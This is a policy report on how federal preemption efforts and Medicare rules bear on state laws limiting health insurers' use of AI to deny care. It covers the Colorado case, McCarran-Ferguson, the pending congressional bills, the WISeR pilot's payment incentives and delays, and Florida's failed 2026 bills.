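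The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but the commission's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list. The order required the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful AI output conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. A rule that a doctor must make the final decision doesn't fit that description, because it doesn't require changes to the model's output.

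### Exceptions that apply only to a future bill

The order's exceptions are child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined." Insurance, health care and consumer protection are not listed, though the last item allows them to be added.

These exceptions limit only the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The task force may still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department may still call one onerous. An exception for insurance would likewise have left state insurance laws open to both.

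### The Colorado case and the Commerce list

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over a 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that Trump's order mentions. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appeared to be the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

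According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department filed its own complaint. It argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies discriminate by race, sex and religion to even out their models' results. By July, Colorado had replaced the law with milder requirements, so a court probably has little left to decide about the original.

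The Colorado law covered insurance among other fields, but it treated insurers as compliant if they followed the state's separate rules on their use of data and algorithms. The case was not about denials of care. The government's argument would also be harder to use against the insurance laws described so far. California and Maryland prohibit discrimination by insurers' software only where it would violate other state or federal law, so they add little to insurers' existing obligations. And requiring a doctor to read the file doesn't classify anyone by race or sex.

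It isn't clear whether Commerce has published its list. In late April, six weeks after the deadline, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still said the department had been "due" to publish the review. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, had expected the list to include Colorado's law. No health insurance law is known to be on the list, and neither the order nor the Colorado case targets one. The loss of broadband money and the communications commission's deadline both depend on the list.

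The order may have affected bills more than laws. Florida's House, for example, deferred to Washington on AI in 2026. But Florida doesn't seem to have been typical, since states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Why an order can't override a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal laws override conflicting state laws. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own agencies. It can't displace a state law unless the president uses a power that the Constitution or Congress has granted, and Congress hasn't passed a law that lets the president cancel state AI laws. Carmel Shachar, a health law specialist at Harvard Law School, has made the same point about Trump's order.

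JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress overrode state law. It says the order will have no real effect on a state law until Commerce refers the law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The referral isn't strictly necessary, since the order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce hasn't listed. A court ruling is necessary, though, so insurers in Texas and Maryland must obey their state's law until a judge rules against it.

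The Justice Department also needs a legal ground to have the law struck down, and a conflict with the president's policy isn't one. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows challenges to laws the attorney general considers unlawful for any other reason. A 1945 statute makes the first two arguments unusually weak against insurance laws.

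### What the McCarran-Ferguson Act adds

In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that insurance was interstate commerce, which threatened the decades-old system of state regulation. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance regulation mainly to the states.

The argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce may work against a state that regulates chatbots, but it is close to useless against an insurance law. Courts have long held that states may not unduly burden trade with other states, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject, and a national insurer could fairly argue that 50 sets of AI rules do so. But in the McCarran-Ferguson Act, Congress declared that its silence should not be a barrier to state regulation of insurance. The Supreme Court has since confirmed that the act removes Commerce Clause limits on states when they regulate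 the business of insurance.

The act also reverses the usual rule on preemption. Courts may not read a federal statute as overriding a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance." If Congress banned state AI laws in general terms without mentioning insurance, California could argue that SB 1120 had survived. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that says the ban includes insurance laws.

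The McCarran-Ferguson Act also limits the Federal Trade Commission. Under it, the FTC Act applies to the business of insurance only to the extent that state law doesn't regulate it. A state that has passed detailed rules on AI in coverage decisions has a good argument that it already regulates this area, so the commission's view of "truthful outputs" is unlikely to threaten those rules much.

This protection doesn't exempt a state from the Constitution's guarantees of equal protection and free speech, so the task force could still use the arguments it made in Colorado or object to a disclosure rule. States may also have to show that their law regulates the "business of insurance", a phrase that courts don't apply to everything an insurer does. In a 1982 antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover an insurer's use of an outside committee to review chiropractors' bills.

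That decision may not threaten laws on utilization review, because the Court said in 1993 that the clause protecting state laws is broader than the antitrust exemption. The clause covers laws meant to ensure that insurers perform their contracts with policyholders, and a rule about when an insurer may refuse to pay for care seems to fit easily within that category. Rules that apply directly to outside review companies or software vendors are somewhat less likely to be protected. The act doesn't help states regulate self-insured employer plans, because ERISA already exempts those plans from most state insurance law.

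### The ten-year ban that failed

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The last term included programs that use statistics or data analysis to produce a score or recommendation to influence a human decision. That description fits a model that estimates how many days of nursing care a patient needs.

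The bill plainly covered use as well as development. It would have threatened the AI provisions in California and, had they passed in time, those in Maryland, Texas and Nebraska. It spared generally applicable laws that treated AI like other methods. Arizona's law, which doesn't mention AI, would very likely have qualified for this exemption. The Arizona Senate, intentionally or not, made the law more resistant to federal preemption when it removed the words "artificial intelligence".

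In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on federal AI legislation, Bullock (2026) wrote that the House plan would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the plan in July 2025.

House Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They were likely to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from the Center for American Progress, which opposes preemption. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in protest. The defense bill went ahead without the measure, and Trump signed his order in December.

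### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House published the recommendations to Congress that Trump had ordered. They would stop states from regulating AI development and from unduly burdening people's use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect consumers and prevent fraud.

The rule on lawful uses is the difficult one for insurance. An insurer may lawfully refuse to cover an unnecessary operation, so it could argue that a state shouldn't make the refusal harder because software helped. California would have a good answer, because SB 1120 bars software from issuing denials that an unlicensed person couldn't lawfully issue either.

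Duties that apply only because an insurer uses AI, such as Maryland's quarterly checks of each tool or Nebraska's public notice, would be harder to defend. Whether they survived would depend on the meaning of "unduly," which Congress would have to define or leave to the courts. The exception for consumer protection might not save them, because it covers general laws and these are specific to AI.

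### The June draft and the line between development and use

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal on June 4, 2026. They published the 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, for comment before introducing a bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most of the draft concerns research, AI's effects on jobs, and catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

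*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The ban is one sentence long and would expire after three years. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the draft, gives examples of the laws the ban would displace, including a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also replace California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models with a federal version.

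States would keep their laws on the implementation, deployment, distribution, offering or use of AI systems, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' summary, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). They would also keep their generally applicable laws and the remedies available under common law, which judges have developed through their decisions. Breach of contract is a traditional common-law claim, so patients could presumably still bring the kind of suit that survived against UnitedHealth.

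On a plain reading, the draft would not override the state insurance laws. An insurer that runs a request for knee surgery through a model is using the model, and a rule requiring a physician to make any denial governs what happens afterward.

Bullock, whose work concerns serious risks from advanced AI, warned that courts could read the ban more broadly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent for interpreting it. He thought the phrase was narrower than a ban on laws "relating to" AI development, but probably broad enough to cover a law that is presented as regulating something else but in practice regulates development.

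Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California said it was regulating sales, but the Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Bullock reasoned that a state AI law would probably be struck down for the same reason if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop a model.

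The draft's definition of development includes training, fine-tuning, other substantial changes to a model's parameters, and deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. Some insurance rules come close to regulating development in this sense. California doesn't let a tool rely solely on a "group dataset", so a vendor might have to retrain a model to take account of each patient's records. Maryland requires insurers to revise their tools when quarterly checks show a need, which could mean retraining a predictive model. Some insurers also belong to companies that build their own tools, so the same business can be both developer and user. UnitedHealth's naviHealth, for example, built nH Predict.

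Even so, these rules would probably survive Bullock's test. An insurer can comply without changing a model, by adding the patient's records at a later step, handing the case to a clinician or dropping the tool. The slaughterhouses in *Harris* had no comparable choice if they wanted to sell their meat in California. The duty of human review is even more likely to survive, because retraining a model wouldn't satisfy it. If the final statute didn't mention insurance, McCarran-Ferguson would give the states a second defense.

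The laws Bullock expected the draft to preempt include a Texas law on harmful uses of AI, Colorado's replacement law and some California privacy rules, but none is about insurers' denials. He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block stronger state laws over the next three years as AI becomes more capable.

### The narrower FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four other members from both parties. Its ban on state laws is much narrower than the one in their draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, states could not impose new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports for the most advanced models. The sponsors aimed the bill at the same California, New York and Illinois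 safety laws. This is close to the exchange Bullock had said would be reasonable, in which Congress displaces only the kinds of state law it replaces.

This bill has the least to do with insurance of the proposals before Congress in 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Cigna's PxDx is not a frontier model because it involves no training. A generative model that an insurer uses to summarize records could be one, but a state insurance rule would apply to the insurer rather than to the model's developer. According to its summary, the bill expressly preserves state regulation of "deployers and users".

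The bill's ban has no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors stronger AI safety rules, objected that it would restrict states "permanently". That objection is serious for safety laws but matters much less for insurance laws, which the bill doesn't cover.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Insurers' use of AI | General consumer protection laws |
|---|---|---|---|
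| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI or automated decisions, for ten years | Covered | Spared if they treat AI like other methods |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and undue burdens on otherwise lawful uses | Partly covered | Spared |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI model development, for three years | Spared, unless courts treat a rule as regulating development | Spared |
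| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, with no expiry date | Spared | Spared |

### The argument over a patchwork

A national insurer can reasonably argue for a single national rule. It may use the same review software everywhere, but it needs separate procedures for Texas's "wholly or partly" test, Nebraska's public notice, Maryland's quarterly reports and Arizona's individual review. These differences don't reflect medical differences between patients. Each new state law requires more legal advice, staff training and software changes, and patients benefit from that work only if the law itself is useful.

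Small companies have the best claim to relief. A legal review costs about the same for a plan with 200,000 members as for one with 20 million, so the small plan pays far more per member. This partly supports the complaint about differing state laws from the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers. It supports AHIP less, because AHIP's members include much larger insurers. Trump's order also expresses concern for start-ups, and those that sell review software have to meet their customers' needs in every state where the customers sell insurance.

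The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar argument about developers. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the bill would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

That argument is stronger for developers than for insurers. A company usually trains a model once and releases it across the country, so it may be unable to meet two states' conflicting demands about training. Health insurers have always worked state by state. They hold state licenses, file policies with state regulators and meet deadlines for answering requests that differ between states. If Congress overrode every state rule on AI, nearly all of those differences would remain.

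Insurers can also reduce the problem by following the strictest rule everywhere. An insurer meets most of what Arizona, California, Nebraska and Texas require of the decision itself if a qualified doctor in the right specialty reads the patient's records and decides independently before every medical denial. Many insurers say they already do this. The remaining burden comes mainly from reports, notices, licensing and inspections.

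The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers who work on insurance, and the NAIC both opposed the 2025 moratorium and defended the states' traditional role in regulating insurance. In response to demands for uniformity, the NAIC can point to its model bulletin as evidence that states can agree on common rules without Congress, though each legislature remains free to add different ones.

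Critics of the June draft wanted federal law to set a floor, a minimum that every state must meet but may exceed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor into a ceiling, a limit that states may not exceed. In a letter published by Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, a group of organizations asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." A floor would help patients in states without an AI law, but it would do little for an insurer that wants the same rules everywhere.

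The best argument for a national rule on AI denials is that only Congress or a federal agency can give the roughly 110 million people in self-insured plans the protections that some state-regulated patients now have. The White House and the insurers' groups rarely make this argument. A federal law could require a clinician to review every medical denial, whoever pays the claims, and set one standard for what counts as review. None of the four proposals in the table would do that. The moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them, and the two Obernolte-Trahan proposals set federal standards for a different problem. Meanwhile, the administration has been testing AI-assisted prior authorization in Medicare through a program called WISeR.

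### After the midterms

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Democrats won control of the House and Senate in November. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come (Targeted News Service).

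No law preempting state AI rules had passed by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then decide which bills reach the floor, which makes another broad moratorium unlikely, though a narrower federal standard is still possible. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thought they could lead to such a standard.

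Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He might well veto a bill that set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, because it would conflict with the single, minimally burdensome standard he called for in the order. Democrats are unlikely to send him the kind of preemption he asked for. If neither side compromises, insurers will still face a growing number of state laws, and the administration will have to challenge those laws one at a time in court.

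## Medicare's AI rules and its own AI trial

The federal government already limits how private insurers may use AI in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 it also began a trial of AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors directly and has rarely required prior authorization. In both programs, a clinician must review denials of care on medical grounds. For much of private insurance, the Trump administration has relied on insurers' voluntary promise to do the same.

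### What Medicare Advantage insurers must do

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule in 2023 that has applied to Medicare Advantage coverage since January 1, 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024). Under the rule and later guidance, an insurer can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. KFF explains that a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

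CMS issued the guidance in a February 2024 memo to insurers. Insurers may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but they must make sure it follows Medicare's rules, according to a passage quoted by the Heart Rhythm Society (2024). A tool breaks those rules if it relies on a larger data set "instead of" the patient's own history, the doctor's advice or the notes in the record, according to a passage quoted in AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*. AAMC gives the example of an insurer that uses AI to refuse a hospital admission without considering the patient's individual circumstances.

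The memo's phrase "instead of" leaves much the same gap as California's ban on relying "solely" on group data, and a tool like nH Predict might comply with either rule. The memo is clearer about what a decision must take into account than about how accurate a tool must be.

In 2024 the Biden administration proposed further rules on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. As an example of such bias, KFF cites a study of algorithms that used past health spending to measure medical need. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had spent less on patients who had less access to care. A clinician reviewing one file at a time would struggle to notice such a pattern, so the requirement for human review doesn't replace the proposed rules.

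### How WISeR reviews a request

The trial in traditional Medicare is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the design.

The first year's list had 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion, skin substitutes for wounds, and arthroscopic surgery on arthritic knees. CMS chose services that already had published coverage criteria and that it considered prone to fraud, waste or overuse. It left out emergency care and services provided only to hospital inpatients.

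A different technology company handles the reviews in each state. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. Humata is also Optum's partner on software for getting hospitals' requests approved. CMS's terms bar the review companies from selling doctors or hospitals a way to obtain approvals, so Humata presumably has to keep the two businesses separate in Oklahoma.

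A doctor who plans to operate on an arthritic knee can ask the company for approval first. The company compares the patient's records with Medicare's existing criteria, and its software may approve the request without a human reviewer. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company is supposed to answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, operate anyway, and appeal when Medicare denies the claim.

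Prior authorization under WISeR is optional, but if the doctor skips it, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, which can take weeks or months. Few clinics would want to take that risk on an expensive implant.

### How the companies earn money

CMS pays its regular claims contractors according to what their reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It pays the WISeR companies a share of the money Medicare doesn't spend. For each service, the formula amounts to:

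payment = *N* × *P* × (1 − *b*) × *s* × *q*

*N* is the number of refused requests that never lead to a paid claim. *P* is the average payment for such a claim in the region over the previous 12 months. *b* is the share of these claims that Medicare's contractors were already denying as unnecessary, *s* is the company's share of the savings, and *q* is an adjustment for quality. Several refusals of the same service for the same patient and doctor within 120 days count as one. If the doctor later wins an appeal, CMS takes back the company's payment.

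The company's share can reach 20%, according to a press release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR. EFF reports that CMS documents it later obtained show a poor quality score cuts the payment by only 5–10%.

Suppose two companies each review 1,000 requests for a treatment that costs Medicare $1,000. Contractors used to deny 3% of claims for the treatment. Each company receives 20% of the savings, so it earns $194 for each refusal that stands. One company refuses only the clearest cases, while the other also refuses doubtful ones and gets the largest quality penalty as a result.

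| | Cautious company | Strict company |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 100 | 200 |
| Refusals later reversed | 20 | 60 |
| Refusals that earn a payment | 80 | 140 |
| Quality penalty | None | 10% |
| Total payment | $15,520 | $24,444 |

The strict company earns $8,924 more, despite the penalty and a higher share of reversals. But it also has to pay clinicians to review 100 more refusals and deal with the resubmissions. It still earns more if that work costs less than about $89 per extra refusal. For a $10,000 treatment, that cost would have to stay below about $892.

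CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* argues that the design discourages wrongful refusals. CMS audits the companies' decisions, makes them bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and can remove a company that is often wrong. The threat of removal from a six-year program probably matters more than a 10% penalty. But most of the other safeguards work only if an auditor picks the case or someone contests the refusal. If a patient with a valid request gives up, the company earns as much as it would for stopping a useless operation.

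### What happened after January

CMS announced WISeR, its AI review program, in June 2025 and started it about six months later. A month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The company said it would approve every Ohio request automatically, without review, until the system was ready, because CMS had refused to delay the start and "auto-affirming is the only path available".

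Even so, by March Ohio doctors were complaining about long waits. One reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the claim. Another described patients "calling our offices crying in pain" while their procedures were on hold. Elsewhere, one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to a CMS status report that EFF obtained.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a *Newsweek* report by Hanson, describes letters of complaint that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS learned in late February that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete ones, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions". Innovaccer missed a January deadline for its online portal and then an extended deadline in February,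 and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

Washington's state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. Hanson reports that procedures the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for spinal injections. In February he arrived to find that he needed approval first. He had to return about a month later, so one injection took ten hours of driving.

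These failures are better evidence against the six-month timetable than against the software, and they don't show that AI made bad medical decisions. Many of them look like the problems of any rushed computer project, and a missing letter delays an operation whether a doctor or a program made the decision.

### Denials and the drop in treatment

EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician's review, according to *Washington Post* figures cited by the Medicare Policy Initiative. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that were not approved at first. Their review may have corrected an overly strict first step, or doctors may have sent better records in the meantime.

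In Texas, 16% of requests were ultimately refused. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. WISeR should have a higher refusal rate because it covers only services that CMS already suspected were overused, so the gap alone isn't alarming. Virtix's record is harder to explain by the choice of services.

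The best evidence on WISeR's effect is a study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota, published in *JAMA* in the fall of 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the program began. In the first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

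The declines were largest in the first three months and then shrank. That pattern would fit with backlogs causing part of the drop, though some doctors may also have performed procedures early, in 2025, to avoid the new rules. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the study can't show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Michael Barnett, a co-author, suggested that doctors may be adapting quickly, in which case WISeR could add paperwork with little change in who gets treated.

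Some of the drop probably came from doctors who stopped proposing the treatments. The formula pays the companies only for requests they refuse, so Medicare keeps all of the savings from requests that doctors never make. This is an inexpensive way to eliminate useless treatments, but patients who needed a treatment their doctor never requested have no refusal to appeal.

CMS can cite earlier prior authorization programs to defend its trial. Medicare spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, partly because of prior authorization. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. These results support prior authorization for carefully chosen services, but because Medicare's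 regular contractors ran those reviews, they don't show that it is safe to pay reviewers a share of the savings.

### The fight over records and funding

EFF asked CMS for its WISeR records on January 29, 2026, and sued for them in March (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026). EFF did not ask the court to stop the program. In September, it released about 1,000 pages of records, which Cohen (2026) summarizes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. The warning letters followed in October.

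The records contain much more about backlogs than about AI. EFF had asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias and invented output, but said in September that important questions about the systems remained unanswered. In June, 31 House Democrats had asked CMS for more basic figures, including the number of approvals and refusals in each state and the time each decision took, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Maryland requires its insurers to report denials every quarter, and it would be reasonable to expect as much from a federal experiment.

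In July the Senate rejected a repeal of WISeR 46–50, along party lines. Democrats were able to force the vote because the GAO had found in May that the notice creating the program was a rule, which CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance.

Opposition also came from the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee, which approved a bill in September 2025 that would ban spending on WISeR. Congress left the ban out of the spending law it passed in February 2026, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. The committee approved a similar ban in June 2026, but that bill stalled, and a stopgap law has kept WISeR running. The stopgap law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents may get another chance within days.

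CMS itself has made few changes to the trial. In April it postponed the trial for two of the services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for narrowing of the lower spine, to allow more time to prepare. It also planned to exempt doctors with high approval rates and proposed a threshold of 90%.

The program could also grow. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, some of which would need much faster decisions than a back injection. CMS wants each service to cost more than reviewing a request for it. As AI makes reviews cheaper, more services will meet that test, and critics worry about the same effect at private insurers.

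### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025, within days of the WISeR announcement, the administration celebrated a pledge by dozens of insurers to reduce prior authorization. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, calls the timing ironic. CMS says in its FAQ that the pledge is meant to remove needless reviews, while WISeR adds reviews only where waste is common. The two policies are compatible in principle, provided CMS keeps its list of services subject to review short.

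The pledge had six parts, including promises by insurers to have medical professionals review all denials made on clinical grounds and to answer most requests in real time by 2027. The first promise resembles the main requirement in many state laws, but the pledge is voluntary, so regulators cannot fine insurers for breaking it.

A year later, some insurers declined to sign an updated pledge and said they would not carry out everything in the original, according to *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026). AHIP says health plans have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, a reduction of 11%. That would help patients, but it doesn't show who reviews the remaining denials.

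Representative Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican and physician who took part in the announcement, now says the pledge has "no teeth". Sabrina Corlette, who studies insurance at Georgetown University, said voluntary pledges rarely make things better for patients.

### Who has to follow the clinician rule

The pledge of clinician review adds little in Medicare Advantage, where the law already requires it. It would matter most to people in self-insured employer plans, which most state AI laws do not cover, if insurers apply it to the plans they administer. The federal government requires clinician review from Medicare's contractors and Medicare Advantage insurers, but people in self-insured plans, the largest group of privately insured people, have only ERISA's general standard and the pledge.

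Trump's executive order threatens states whose AI laws his administration considers onerous. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that WISeR could hurt those states further, because vendors could present it as a "new, federally accepted standard". I think WISeR helps the states at least as much as it hurts them. The Justice Department would find it awkward to argue in court that requiring a clinician to review denials is an undue burden when CMS requires the same of its own contractors.

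WISeR's way of paying for reviews is a poor model. Nebraska bars insurers from paying reviewers based on how many denials they issue. Under WISeR, CMS pays the review companies rather than their individual clinicians, but the companies earn money only when they refuse care.

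## Florida's failed bills

Florida's legislature considered two separate sets of AI bills in its 2026 session, which reports often treat as one. Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" drew most of the attention, and he announced it with limits on AI in insurance claims. But SB 482, the bill that carried the name, contained no insurance rules. The insurance rules were in HB 527 and its Senate companion, SB 202. All three bills died on March 13, 2026.

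### What DeSantis proposed and what SB 482 contained

DeSantis announced his plan on December 4, 2025, a week before Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025), from the Governor's Press Office, lists insurance last of nine items. The plan would bar insurers from using AI as the "sole determination in adjusting or denying a claim". Insurers that used AI for claims would have to explain how they used it and let the state's Office of Insurance Regulation inspect their models for unfair trade practices.

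Tom Leek, a Republican state senator, filed SB 482 on December 22 without any limits on insurers' use of AI. The Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), the text as filed, covers children's use of companion chatbots, notices that a user is talking to a bot, the sale of personal data, the commercial use of people's likenesses, and government contracts with AI companies tied to certain foreign countries. Its list of Floridians' rights does not include a right to have a person decide an insurance claim. The Senate later added rules for AI in schools, but none for insurers. The bill's official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026), lists 13 statutes the final version would have affected, none of them in the insurance code.

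SB 482 would still have affected insurers in small ways unrelated to denials. An insurer with a chatbot on its website would probably have had to tell customers they were not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and every hour after that. The bill might also have limited insurers' disclosure of users' personal information, because its definition of "artificial intelligence technology company" included any business that "implements" AI.

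Leek may have left insurance out because other legislators were already working on it. Senator Jennifer Bradley, also a Republican, had sponsored the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 794* (2025), a bill on human review of claim denials that died in an appropriations committee in June 2025. She filed SB 202 that October, seven weeks before DeSantis's announcement, so he was backing an existing idea. Representative Hillary Cassel, a Republican from Dania Beach, filed an identical bill in the House in November.

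The table uses the Florida Senate's official histories of the insurance bills, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) and *SB 202* (2025), and the official history of SB 482.

| | SB 482 | HB 527 | SB 202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chatbots, children, personal data, likenesses | Denied and reduced insurance claims | Denied and reduced insurance claims |
| Filed | December 22, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | October 15, 2025 |
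| Floor vote | Senate 35–2, March 4, 2026 | House 108–0, March 5, 2026 | None |
| Where it died on March 13 | House, which never took it up | Senate Rules Committee | Senate Banking and Insurance Committee, with no recorded hearing |

### What the human reviewer had to do

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), the version of HB 527 that the House passed, would have let insurers use AI to process claims and recommend denials. But it prohibited using AI as the sole basis for denying a claim or reducing a payment, and required a "qualified human professional" to make the decision. If AI had helped process the claim, that person had to analyze the facts and the policy's terms independently of the AI and check the accuracy of the AI's output before denying the claim or reducing the payment.

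These duties went well beyond an ordinary sole-basis rule like Nebraska's. HB 527 would have required a separate analysis, much as Arizona does, and then a check of the software's work on that claim. California and Maryland require insurers to check their tools only periodically. But HB 527 did not define "independently", so it is unclear whether a reviewer could read the AI's recommendation before starting the analysis. A reviewer who read the recommendation first would probably find it hard to ignore.

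HB 527 would have required the reviewer to have authority under Florida's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim, but not a medical license. California, Illinois and Maryland all require a clinician to make denials on medical grounds. Other Florida rules may have required a doctor for some of these decisions. An adjuster without medical training could easily check whether an AI summary quoted the policy correctly, but would struggle to judge whether a model had correctly estimated how many days of nursing care a patient with a broken leg needed.

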